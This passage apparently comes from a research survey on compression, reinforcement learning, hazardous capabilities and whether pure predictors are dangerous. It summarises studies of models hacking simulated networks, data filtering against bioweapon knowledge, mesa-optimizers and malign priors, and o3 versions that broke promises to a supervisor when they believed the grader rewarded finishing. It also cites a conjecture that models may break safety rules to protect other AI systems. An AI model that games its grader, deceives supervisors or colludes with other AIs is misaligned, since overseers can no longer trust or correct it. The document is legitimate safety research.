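A fall in coverage is ambiguous too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one in eight is correct, the estimated chance of success in 256 attempts is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise it further, but still narrows the range of answers. When they followed individual problems through training, some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number of others dropped out. The total fell even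 though the model had gained something. Training only on problems with no successes so far raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. (They score a wrong answer −1 rather than 0, so the model can presumably still learn to avoid failed approaches.)

Gains of this kind seem to be small in released models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained on rewards with the reasoning models they started from. Some of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit, and some from answering more reliably. The rest, which Yang calls reach, came from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts, minus the reverse cases. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of four test sets. ProRL v2, from the work on prolonged training, improved on physics at its training limit only by finishing in time. However, all the starting models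 had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which probably left less for rewards to add.

The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised training on solutions to the same questions came first, it had already supplied the new solutions, and reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 but slightly reduced pass@32.

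The amount of feedback a model receives in later training does not settle how much of its ability comes from that training. The run by Cheng and colleagues scored about 1.6 million answers, and a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the model received no more than about 200 kilobytes of information from the checker, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus. But AlphaZero's chess shows that, with enough computation, a learner can gain a great deal of skill from very little feedback.

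### A controlled study in chess

Most of these studies begin with a model whose pretraining data nobody outside the developer has seen. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (July 2026) avoided this problem by doing all the training themselves, on chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then gave them supervised training on puzzles, using reasoning traces made of possible continuations sampled from a pretrained model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. They studied 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles.

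For puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the share R that a model solves on the first attempt roughly follows

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The first term is the score at a fixed reference amount of computation, C_ref. The factor g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in computation adds.

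Loss predicted the final score, with a rank correlation of −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Pretraining was the better use of a small total budget, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern in mathematics. So code length can help forecast what a model will do after post-training, at least when the data and the rest of the training recipe stay the same.

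On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into a model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often. The models therefore improved only a little when given 16 attempts at a puzzle, and larger models sometimes got slightly worse. The models also learned to consider more alternatives, but not to look further ahead.

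A move with a probability of 4% would almost certainly turn up in 128 attempts, so it is hardly absent. But the model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row only about once in 16,000 attempts. If training raised the probability of each move to 50%, the model would solve the puzzle about once in eight attempts. Training that looks like elicitation for each move is therefore close to adding a new ability for the whole puzzle. Much of the disagreement may come from studying tasks of different lengths.

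### Code length for systems with tools

Many deployed systems also search for documents, run programs and respond to error messages. *Agentic System as Compressor* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) extends code length to such systems. A sender and a receiver share the model, tools and task description. The code length is the size of the message the receiver still needs to reconstruct an acceptable result, and a tool's value is the average number of bits by which it shortens this message.

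| Task | Added component | Bits without | Bits with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text with every line reversed | a program that reverses lines | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | a list of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Answers to factual questions | relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |
| Proteins from a given family | feedback from a checker | 403 per protein | 27.6 per protein |

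This measure, like the code length of a single model's answers, can show progress that success rates don't show. In Qin and Zhang's example, raising a success probability from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits.

However, the numbers are hard to interpret as measures of intelligence. A typical chess position has 30 to 35 legal moves, so choosing among them at random would take about 5 bits per move. The system with the list needed 6.55 bits, so the saving came from the list and not from skill at chess. In the protein task, a success took about 6 bits and a failure more than 1,000, so the large saving mostly reflects a rise in the success rate from 68% to 98%.

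The message also doesn't include the tools themselves. A system with every answer in a shared database would need almost no bits. The Hutter Prize closes this loophole by counting the size of the decompressor. Qin and Zhang describe these as small experiments to test the method and say the figures shouldn't be extrapolated to deployed systems.

### What compression can take credit for

Base models can do school mathematics, some competition mathematics and short programming tasks on the first attempt. With hundreds or thousands of attempts, they can also find valid solutions to some much harder problems. They gain these abilities without reward-based training, although the pretraining text of recent models may include worked reasoning generated by other models.

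High reliability on hard problems has mostly appeared after post-training. The same is true of long tasks in which a model runs commands, reads the results and changes its plan, such as Claude Mythos Preview's exploit development. Researchers rarely test base models on such tasks, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that they can't do them. *NeuReasoner* (2026) notes that the evidence for hidden ability comes mainly from mathematics and programming, and finds that risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty remain hard to recover by elicitation alone.

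To separate the effects of pretraining and later training, researchers would need to start from one base model with known training data and give it the same tasks, tools and token limits before and after reinforcement learning. The base model should get the best available prompting and sampling, and perhaps brief training on the format of answers, but no solutions. An automatic checker should then measure how often each version completes the whole task. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, later training has to supply only about 10 bits of selection, and it would be fair to say that the ability came from pretraining. If the base model's chance of success is nearer 2⁻¹⁰⁰, no practical amount of sampling would find a success, and most of the ability would have come from the reward or the tools. Repeating the experiment with a base model whose training data left out the subject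 would show how much of the ability came from text about it.

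## How hazardous abilities relate to general ability and to training data

Step 5 of the argument from compression to danger is that broad ability includes hazardous ability. How well this claim holds depends on where the hazardous ability comes from.

One way a model can gain hazardous abilities is by improving at general skills. To find a security flaw in a program, a model has to read the code closely, work out what it does with unusual input, and test the guess. Debugging involves much the same work, so a model that gets better at debugging will probably get better at hacking too, even if nobody trains it to attack anything.

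The other route is specific knowledge. A model can reason very well and still not know how a particular virus behaves, because scientists had to find that out by experiment. Unless the model can run its own experiments, it has to get such facts from its training data or from text that a user or search tool supplies.

Most real hazards involve both specific knowledge and general skill. An attacker needs to know about particular software, and someone misusing biology would also need planning and laboratory skill. But if a developer removes a subject from the training data, this should greatly reduce a hazard that depends mainly on knowledge and hardly affect one that depends mainly on general skill.

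### Do hazard scores follow general scores?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and others combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capabilities score, then compared it with results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and with the computation used in training. Measures of weaponization risk had a significant negative correlation with the capabilities score. A higher score on a safety benchmark normally means a safer model, so this negative correlation suggests that more capable models knew more about dangerous subjects.

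Those models are now old, and there seems to be no equally broad comparison of current ones, but newer results suggest the same conclusion. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological content filter turned off. This general-purpose model outscored every human expert on SecureBio's tests of expert-level knowledge in biology and biosecurity.

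Hacking skill also seems to keep pace with general ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models with downloadable weights lagged behind the best closed models in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Researchers put the gap in general capability at 6 to 12 months around that time. By mid-2026, the cyber gap for the models AISI tested had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. The comparison is coarse, but similar gaps are what one would expect if hacking skill came mostly with general skill.

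High scores on knowledge tests can overstate the danger, because knowing the answer to a question is evidently different from being able to carry out the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews studies of how much AI helps people with biological work. In one, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. In another, with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks.

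These correlations can't separate the two routes either, because more capable models have usually trained on more text, including more biology. To find out whether general ability brings hazardous knowledge with it, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else fixed.

### Where hacking ability stands

The most striking recent evidence for the general-skill route comes from a hacking test called Zero Energy. It simulates a company network with much stronger security than AISI's earlier tests, and its builders didn't plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models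 broke in on every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. In Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. That looks more like general problem-solving than recalling known attacks.

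The test was still easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category.

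OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only the goal. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this standard. Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets remain difficult for at least the older model.

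It is harder to say how much of this is a by-product of general skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in autonomy and programming, without explicit training in hacking. But an outside tester sees only that the abilities improved together. The test results could look the same if the developer had also trained the model on security tasks, which is why people still disagree about Mythos Preview.

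All of these models had been through post-training after learning to predict text, and they could run commands and read the results for hours. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase per year. Reasoning models, which developers make by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining, appeared at the start of that period. The cyber results therefore support step 5 much better than they support the claim that compression alone produces hazardous ability.

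### Removing a subject before training

The most thorough experiment on the knowledge route kept the objective the same and changed the text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted some of the models to lack "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts that come from fields close to dangerous ones but are harmless enough to appear in a public test.

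They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on these subjects, then flagged any training document with two or more of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training collection and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. A milder version used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the second collection, and removed only 5.0% of that collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the number of training tokens equal.

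The effect is hard to measure with the usual multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, because guessing strategies can score well on it. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model soon after it passed 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together. Instead, they measured how probable the model finds each answer, adjusted for length, which amounts to finding the answer it would encode in the fewest bits for its length.

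In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models with a post-training safeguard that scrambles this kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. But the tests were fairly easy and the models were small by current standards. The strict filter also removed about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

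The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as models with post-training safeguards did. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid the post-training safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not much in absolute terms.

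Filtering doesn't help when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant paper's abstract at hand. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and use it, so a model with a search tool might get around its ignorance. (They add that anyone who has such a search tool could also use it without the model.)

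In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The models' margin above chance on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, and they kept their useful abilities. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, that would take a score of 55% down to 45%. The filtered models retained most of their advantage over guessing, so either the filter missed some relevant text or the models could work out many of the answers from what remained.

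### Larger models don't make up for missing data

If general ability supplied the missing knowledge, filtering should matter less as models grow. Two studies from 2026 found the opposite.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to prevent language models from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because models of the size they could afford are too weak for anyone to measure truly dangerous abilities. Most filters remove whole documents, but a model can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual medical tokens from the objective:

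$$L = \sum_{t} m_t \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here m is 0 for a token that a classifier marks as medical and 1 for every other token. The model still minimizes a code length, but medical tokens don't count toward it. In a stricter version, the researchers also hid those tokens from the model.

In this stricter version, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computation. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The setback in medicine grew with model size.

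*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The models learned by predicting hidden amino acids from those on both sides. This is close to next-token prediction, but the losses don't add up to the size of a compressed file. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

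One of their tests ranked mutations by predicted effect on a protein and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows how much the score rose between the smallest and largest models.

| Proteins tested | Trained on all proteins | Trained without viral proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Without the viral data, the larger model improved as much on non-viral proteins as it did with that data, but only 36% as much on viral proteins. That 36% came from what the model learned from other proteins. The plausible range is wide, from 13% to 60%, and one family of viruses accounts for most of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured skill at prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

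Over the range of sizes tested in both studies, larger models mainly learned more from the data they had. Step 5 is therefore weak where the hazard depends on specialist facts. However, both studies used small models, and a much larger model might reconstruct more of what is missing from its training data.

### Evo 2, a model that learned only from DNA

Language models are trained on text about almost everything, which makes it hard to trace an ability to one part of the data. Genome models are a simpler case. Evo 2 learned to predict DNA by training on about nine trillion letters of it from all the major branches of life. Its training data didn't include written explanations of what genes do.

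Even so, predicting DNA teaches a model something about function. Evolution tends to weed out damaging mutations, so the letters at important positions vary little between related organisms. A good predictor learns to give the usual letters there a high probability. If it gives the usual letter 0.96 and a mutated one 0.01, the mutation adds log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits, to the code length. A large increase like this is a sign that the mutation may harm the organism.

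A program can generate new DNA by sampling from the same probabilities one letter at a time. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Design wasn't part of the training objective, so this is a clear case of a narrow predictive objective leading to a powerful ability. People still decided what to generate, selected designs and tested them.

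Evo 2's developers anticipated the risk of misuse. According to Maiwald and colleagues, they excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. (Chan and colleagues mention only viruses that infect humans, a subset of these.) The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also excluded a large set of viral proteins. That model became substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training can restore some of the excluded knowledge, so the effects of exclusion may not last.

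Such precautions are rare. Epoch AI, a research organization, found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4% of biological AI models other than language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

Evaluations also show that genome models are far from being able to design whatever a user might want. Chan and colleagues report that Evo 2's output poorly reproduces the large-scale organization of real genomes, and that its working phage designs stayed close to known phages. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

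*ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 genome models, including versions of Evo, on tasks involving viruses. The models were much less accurate at classifying viruses from unfamiliar groups, or from later years than the viruses they had learned from. Generative models that predicted sequences well didn't reliably produce biologically valid ones. Ye and colleagues see a latent security risk in this mismatch, but it could just as well mean that some models are less dangerous than you would expect from their losses. Either way, code length is a poor guide to what a generated genome would do.

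### When the choice of data changes the hazard

If the training objective stays the same, the choice of data matters most when a hazard depends on specific facts, a filter can find the text that contains them, and the finished system can't get them elsewhere. Biology meets the first condition better than hacking does. The filtering experiments suggest that the second can be met, at least for small models. The third depends on how people use the model, since a search tool or a document in the prompt can supply what the training data lacked.

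Hacking probably doesn't meet even the first condition. A developer could remove articles about cyberattacks, but models can also learn to find flaws from ordinary code, bug reports and documentation, and a model trained without any of those couldn't program. This is an inference, since none of these filtering experiments tested hacking, but it fits AISI's view that hacking ability now comes largely from general improvements.

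O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. Other researchers found that removing toxic text could make models less robust to some attempts to provoke bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise facts, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

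Where data does matter, broader filters aren't always much better. In Maiwald and colleagues' models with 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the training entries and made viral proteins about 0.15 bits per amino acid harder to predict. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, more than 40 times as many entries, but made viral proteins only about 0.23 bits harder to predict. When the researchers removed only some groups of viruses, predictions worsened mostly for those groups. This makes narrow filtering practical, but a filter therefore offers little protection against a danger its designers didn't think of.

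Adding data can have as large an effect as removing it. Ye and colleagues improved a small genome model's performance by 67.5% by retraining it on more varied data, and they conclude that variety matters more than size for these tasks. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarizes a report by the US National Academies that treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, so releasing a new one could matter more than building a larger model. Measuring a new dataset's epiplexity, or learnable structure, wouldn't show whether the dataset was dangerous.

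A hazardous skill, like other rare skills, can have very little effect on the overall loss. Suppose that viral proteins and their close relatives make up 4.8% of a mixed test set, the same share as in the training entries. A penalty of 0.23 bits per amino acid on those proteins would raise the average loss by only about 0.011 bits.

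## Whether a system trained only to predict is dangerous by itself

A model that can find and exploit a software flaw won't necessarily try to. Its abilities are what it can do when directed, and its aims are the outcomes, if any, that it works towards. People can use a capable model to do harm even if it has no aims of its own. It is less clear whether training on prediction alone could give a model aims that nobody intended.

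A hypothetical example makes the arguments easier to compare. A user gives a near-perfect text predictor, trained on everything published so far, the top of a research paper to continue. The text consists of the title "A reliable test of whether an AI system is honest", two names and the date March 2041. The user hopes the predictor will produce the paper years before researchers would write it.

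### Why accuracy might be a safe thing to train for

During pretraining, the text a model has to predict already exists, and the model's outputs cannot change it. Pretraining therefore never reinforces a prediction for its effects, whereas reward training reinforces whatever led to good results. A pure predictor asked for the 2041 paper has not been trained to persuade readers or keep itself in use. Its continuation depends only on which words would probably follow that heading.

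*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and others, 2025) proposes to build on this difference with "Scientist AI", a powerful system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One use would be to help people build even smarter AI more safely. To keep it from becoming an agent, its developers would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world, or ask it only about hypothetical situations.

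Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They don't regard ordinary pretraining as safe enough, because a model that imitates human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. They propose rewriting the training data so that an engineer's sentence "the bridge is safe" becomes a record that the engineer wrote it on a certain date. Whether the bridge is safe becomes a hidden variable. The Predictor estimates the probability that it is, treating the bridge's safety as one possible explanation for what the engineer wrote. Only measurements, proofs and program outputs count directly as facts.

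With such a system, separate code would propose tests of honesty, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that each one works. The user wouldn't ask what text follows the 2041 heading. The Predictor would also estimate the harm that publishing an answer might do, and the code would withhold any answer whose estimated risk was too high.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would probably cause serious harm despite this check:

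$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

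Nobody has measured either number, and the proposal doesn't yet include a complete method for rewriting the data. The bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. The reasoning is careful, but its reassuring conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions.

### Characters in the text

The pseudonymous writer janus has a different account of why existing language models might lack aims. Janus calls a language model a simulator. By repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the text, it produces whatever characters fit. It can continue a murderer's confession and then a nurse's diary without sharing either character's aims. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this account with early researchers' speculations about AI systems that pursue a built-in goal, carry out orders or answer questions.

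On this account, the 2041 paper should be about as trustworthy as the kind of authors the heading suggests. But existing documents with future dates are mostly fiction, forecasts or misprints, so an accurate predictor might well continue with a short story about a research paper. Better prediction wouldn't help the user, because the story is the likelier text.

The aims of a character the model plays can still matter. If the model writes a fictional saboteur's commands and a program runs them, the damage is real even though the model has no lasting goal of causing it. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that some models may break safety rules to protect other AI systems because they imitate human drives. This is a conjecture, and later training may also have contributed to the behavior.

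### Predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers before the primes themselves. Like a list of hashes before their passwords, it is much easier to write than to predict. A more ordinary example is the results section of a scientific paper, where the scientists report what happened in their experiment but a predictor has to work out the result beforehand. To predict the results in the 2041 paper, a model would have to predict whether the test of honesty works.

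Yudkowsky also compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes without being prone to them herself. He would be surprised if models trained this way thought like people. If he is right, the characters in a model's output may reveal little about the system that produces them.

Readers of his post replied that the hardest version of a task doesn't determine what a real model learns. If you play rock-paper-scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong cipher, perfect play requires breaking the cipher. A program that learns the game will probably win only a third of the time. A model with limited computation likewise has easier ways to save bits than learning to factor large numbers. It may also reason best by predicting the steps a person would write down, in which case its methods are largely human.

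This reply seems right for models near human ability but weaker for the near-perfect predictor in the example. Yudkowsky's examples show that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. But they are about ability, and by themselves they give no reason to expect a harmful aim.

### Who would write the paper in 2041?

AI systems may write many research papers by 2041, and a near-perfect predictor would have to account for that when predicting a paper from that year. If one of those systems were hostile to people, it might publish a convincing test of honesty that dishonest systems can pass. The predictor could then produce the same dangerous paper just by accurately predicting what that system would write.

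In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and others point out that asking a predictor for a more impressive document means asking it to assume something less likely, which increases this risk. To use invented numbers, suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance that a hostile AI able to write such documents exists, and a 50% chance that such an AI would write this one. The probability that the AI wrote the document then depends on how likely people would be to write it without that AI.

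| Chance that people would write the paper | Chance that a hostile AI wrote it |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

Hubinger and others add that the gamble may still be worthwhile if the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists is well below 50%. In the last row, the user has a 17% chance of getting a paper written by people, compared with a 0.1% chance that people will write one if everyone waits. But a sabotaged paper could be much worse than no paper.

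The user can lower the risk by asking for less, for instance a modest advance dated next year by researchers with a known record. The risk is also lower with less capable models, because a model can't reproduce a superintelligence's work without much of the necessary ability, and today's models may treat the date as little more than a cue about style. The risk should therefore grow as predictors improve, which is a concern if they are meant to be a safe route to advanced AI.

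### Predictions that change what they predict

If someone published the predicted paper under its own heading, the prediction would come true almost regardless of the paper's contents, so accuracy alone couldn't determine which of many possible papers the predictor should produce.

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up becomes the actual probability. A forecaster who always says 75% and one who always says 25% are both perfectly calibrated, but over 100 steps the number rises by about 50 with the first and falls by about 50 with the second.

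If training scored these forecasts after publication, it would favour some over others. A forecast of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit per step, while a forecast of 75% or 25% has an average loss of only 0.81 bits because the outcome is more predictable. Training would therefore reward steering the number in either direction, even though the objective is only accurate prediction.

Ordinary pretraining mostly avoids rewarding a model for its own effects because the text is fixed before training starts. Bengio and colleagues also rule out choosing between versions of a Predictor by how accurate their forecasts turn out to be after release. When several forecasts would fulfil themselves, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. Some influence could still build up over generations of models, since people publish text written with one model and developers train the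 next on it, but this is much slower and less direct than such a reward.

Under the formal version of the requirement, the Predictor must treat mirror-image futures alike. In the example, this rules out steering the number towards +10 from both sides but not steering it towards 0, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

### An optimizer inside the predictor

Training is a search for weights that give a low loss, and the network it finds might itself search for ways to achieve some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and others, calls the training method the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. The network's goal could differ from the one its developers trained it on, and the training method's safety properties might not carry over to the network.

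Hubinger and others argue that a preference for simple models could make this more likely. A chess program that searches for good moves can fit in a few kilobytes, while a list of replies to every position wouldn't fit in any computer. If training favours short descriptions, as compression does, it may favour a compact search procedure over a long list of learned responses.

But a network could use search without having any goal in the world. To predict a grandmaster's next move, it might search for strong moves and give them high probabilities, without aiming for either player to win. To be dangerous in the way Hubinger and others fear, it would need an aim such as staying in use, and it would have to predict accurately during training as a means to that aim. Repeatedly reasoning from the aim to the need for accurate predictions takes computation that a limited network could use to predict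 the text. Gradient descent also doesn't reliably find the simplest general procedure. The orbit model, for example, never learned Newton's law.

Knowing that a system was trained only to predict isn't enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that people are predictors of their own sensations on the same level that an AI is a next-token predictor. People still have goals. But they are an imperfect example, because prediction, evolution and rewards all shaped them.

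This dispute is largely about the size of C in Bengio and colleagues' bound. Training that never directly rewards a harmful aim could still favour one that happens to accompany features that lower the loss, and C might then be enormous. Bengio and colleagues expect that a dangerous internal optimizer would either show up in the Predictor's stated reasons or require many coordinated errors, but they concede that a network could have beliefs it never states. There seems to be no clear example of a model that acquired a hidden, lasting aim from next-token prediction alone, but few tests could reliably detect such an aim.

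### Agents inside the hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that even a perfect predictor might not be safe to consult. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that fits the data, and some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings could evolve. If such beings worked out that someone elsewhere was using the predictor to make important decisions, they could make part of their universe reproduce that person's data exactly, then depart from it at a moment of their choosing.

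Their program would compete with the true explanation, which has to specify our laws of physics and where in our universe to find this stream of data. The beings could put their copy somewhere easier to specify, and limit themselves to data on which a lot depends. If this made their program 10 bits shorter, it would have about 1,000 times as much weight. The two programs would agree on all the data up to the departure, so collecting more of it wouldn't help to tell them apart. The 2041 paper would be an obvious moment to depart, since it might lead people to trust dangerous AI systems.

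Solomonoff's theorem gives little protection here. It limits the total error, but if the source's program is 1,000 bits long, that limit allows hundreds of completely wrong predictions, and they could come at the worst possible time.

The best reply is that no practical learner can simulate universes to predict text, so none could run these programs. The argument also rests on speculation that the beings' program would be shorter than the true explanation and that the beings would care about our decisions.

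A weaker form of the problem does affect Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor to match an ideal set of probabilities, and they assume those probabilities are safe to use with the harm check. If a hidden strategic actor had influenced them, the Predictor could be dangerous without making any of the coordinated errors that the bound treats as rare. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate manipulation of the data or starting assumptions. In practice, the most likely manipulators are people who plant text where developers will collect it.

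### What reward training adds

Evidence that models come to pursue goals is stronger for reward training than for prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. It tested whether the model does what it believes the grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward.

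They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
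| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The model's choices also matched the grader's preferences more as training went on, on average across 14 coding tests, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

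These effects are large, but even the early version of o3 had been through some reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't include a pure predictor. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and didn't find the effect.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, offer a mechanism by which reward training can spread a trait that nobody chose to reward. They derive the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

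$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

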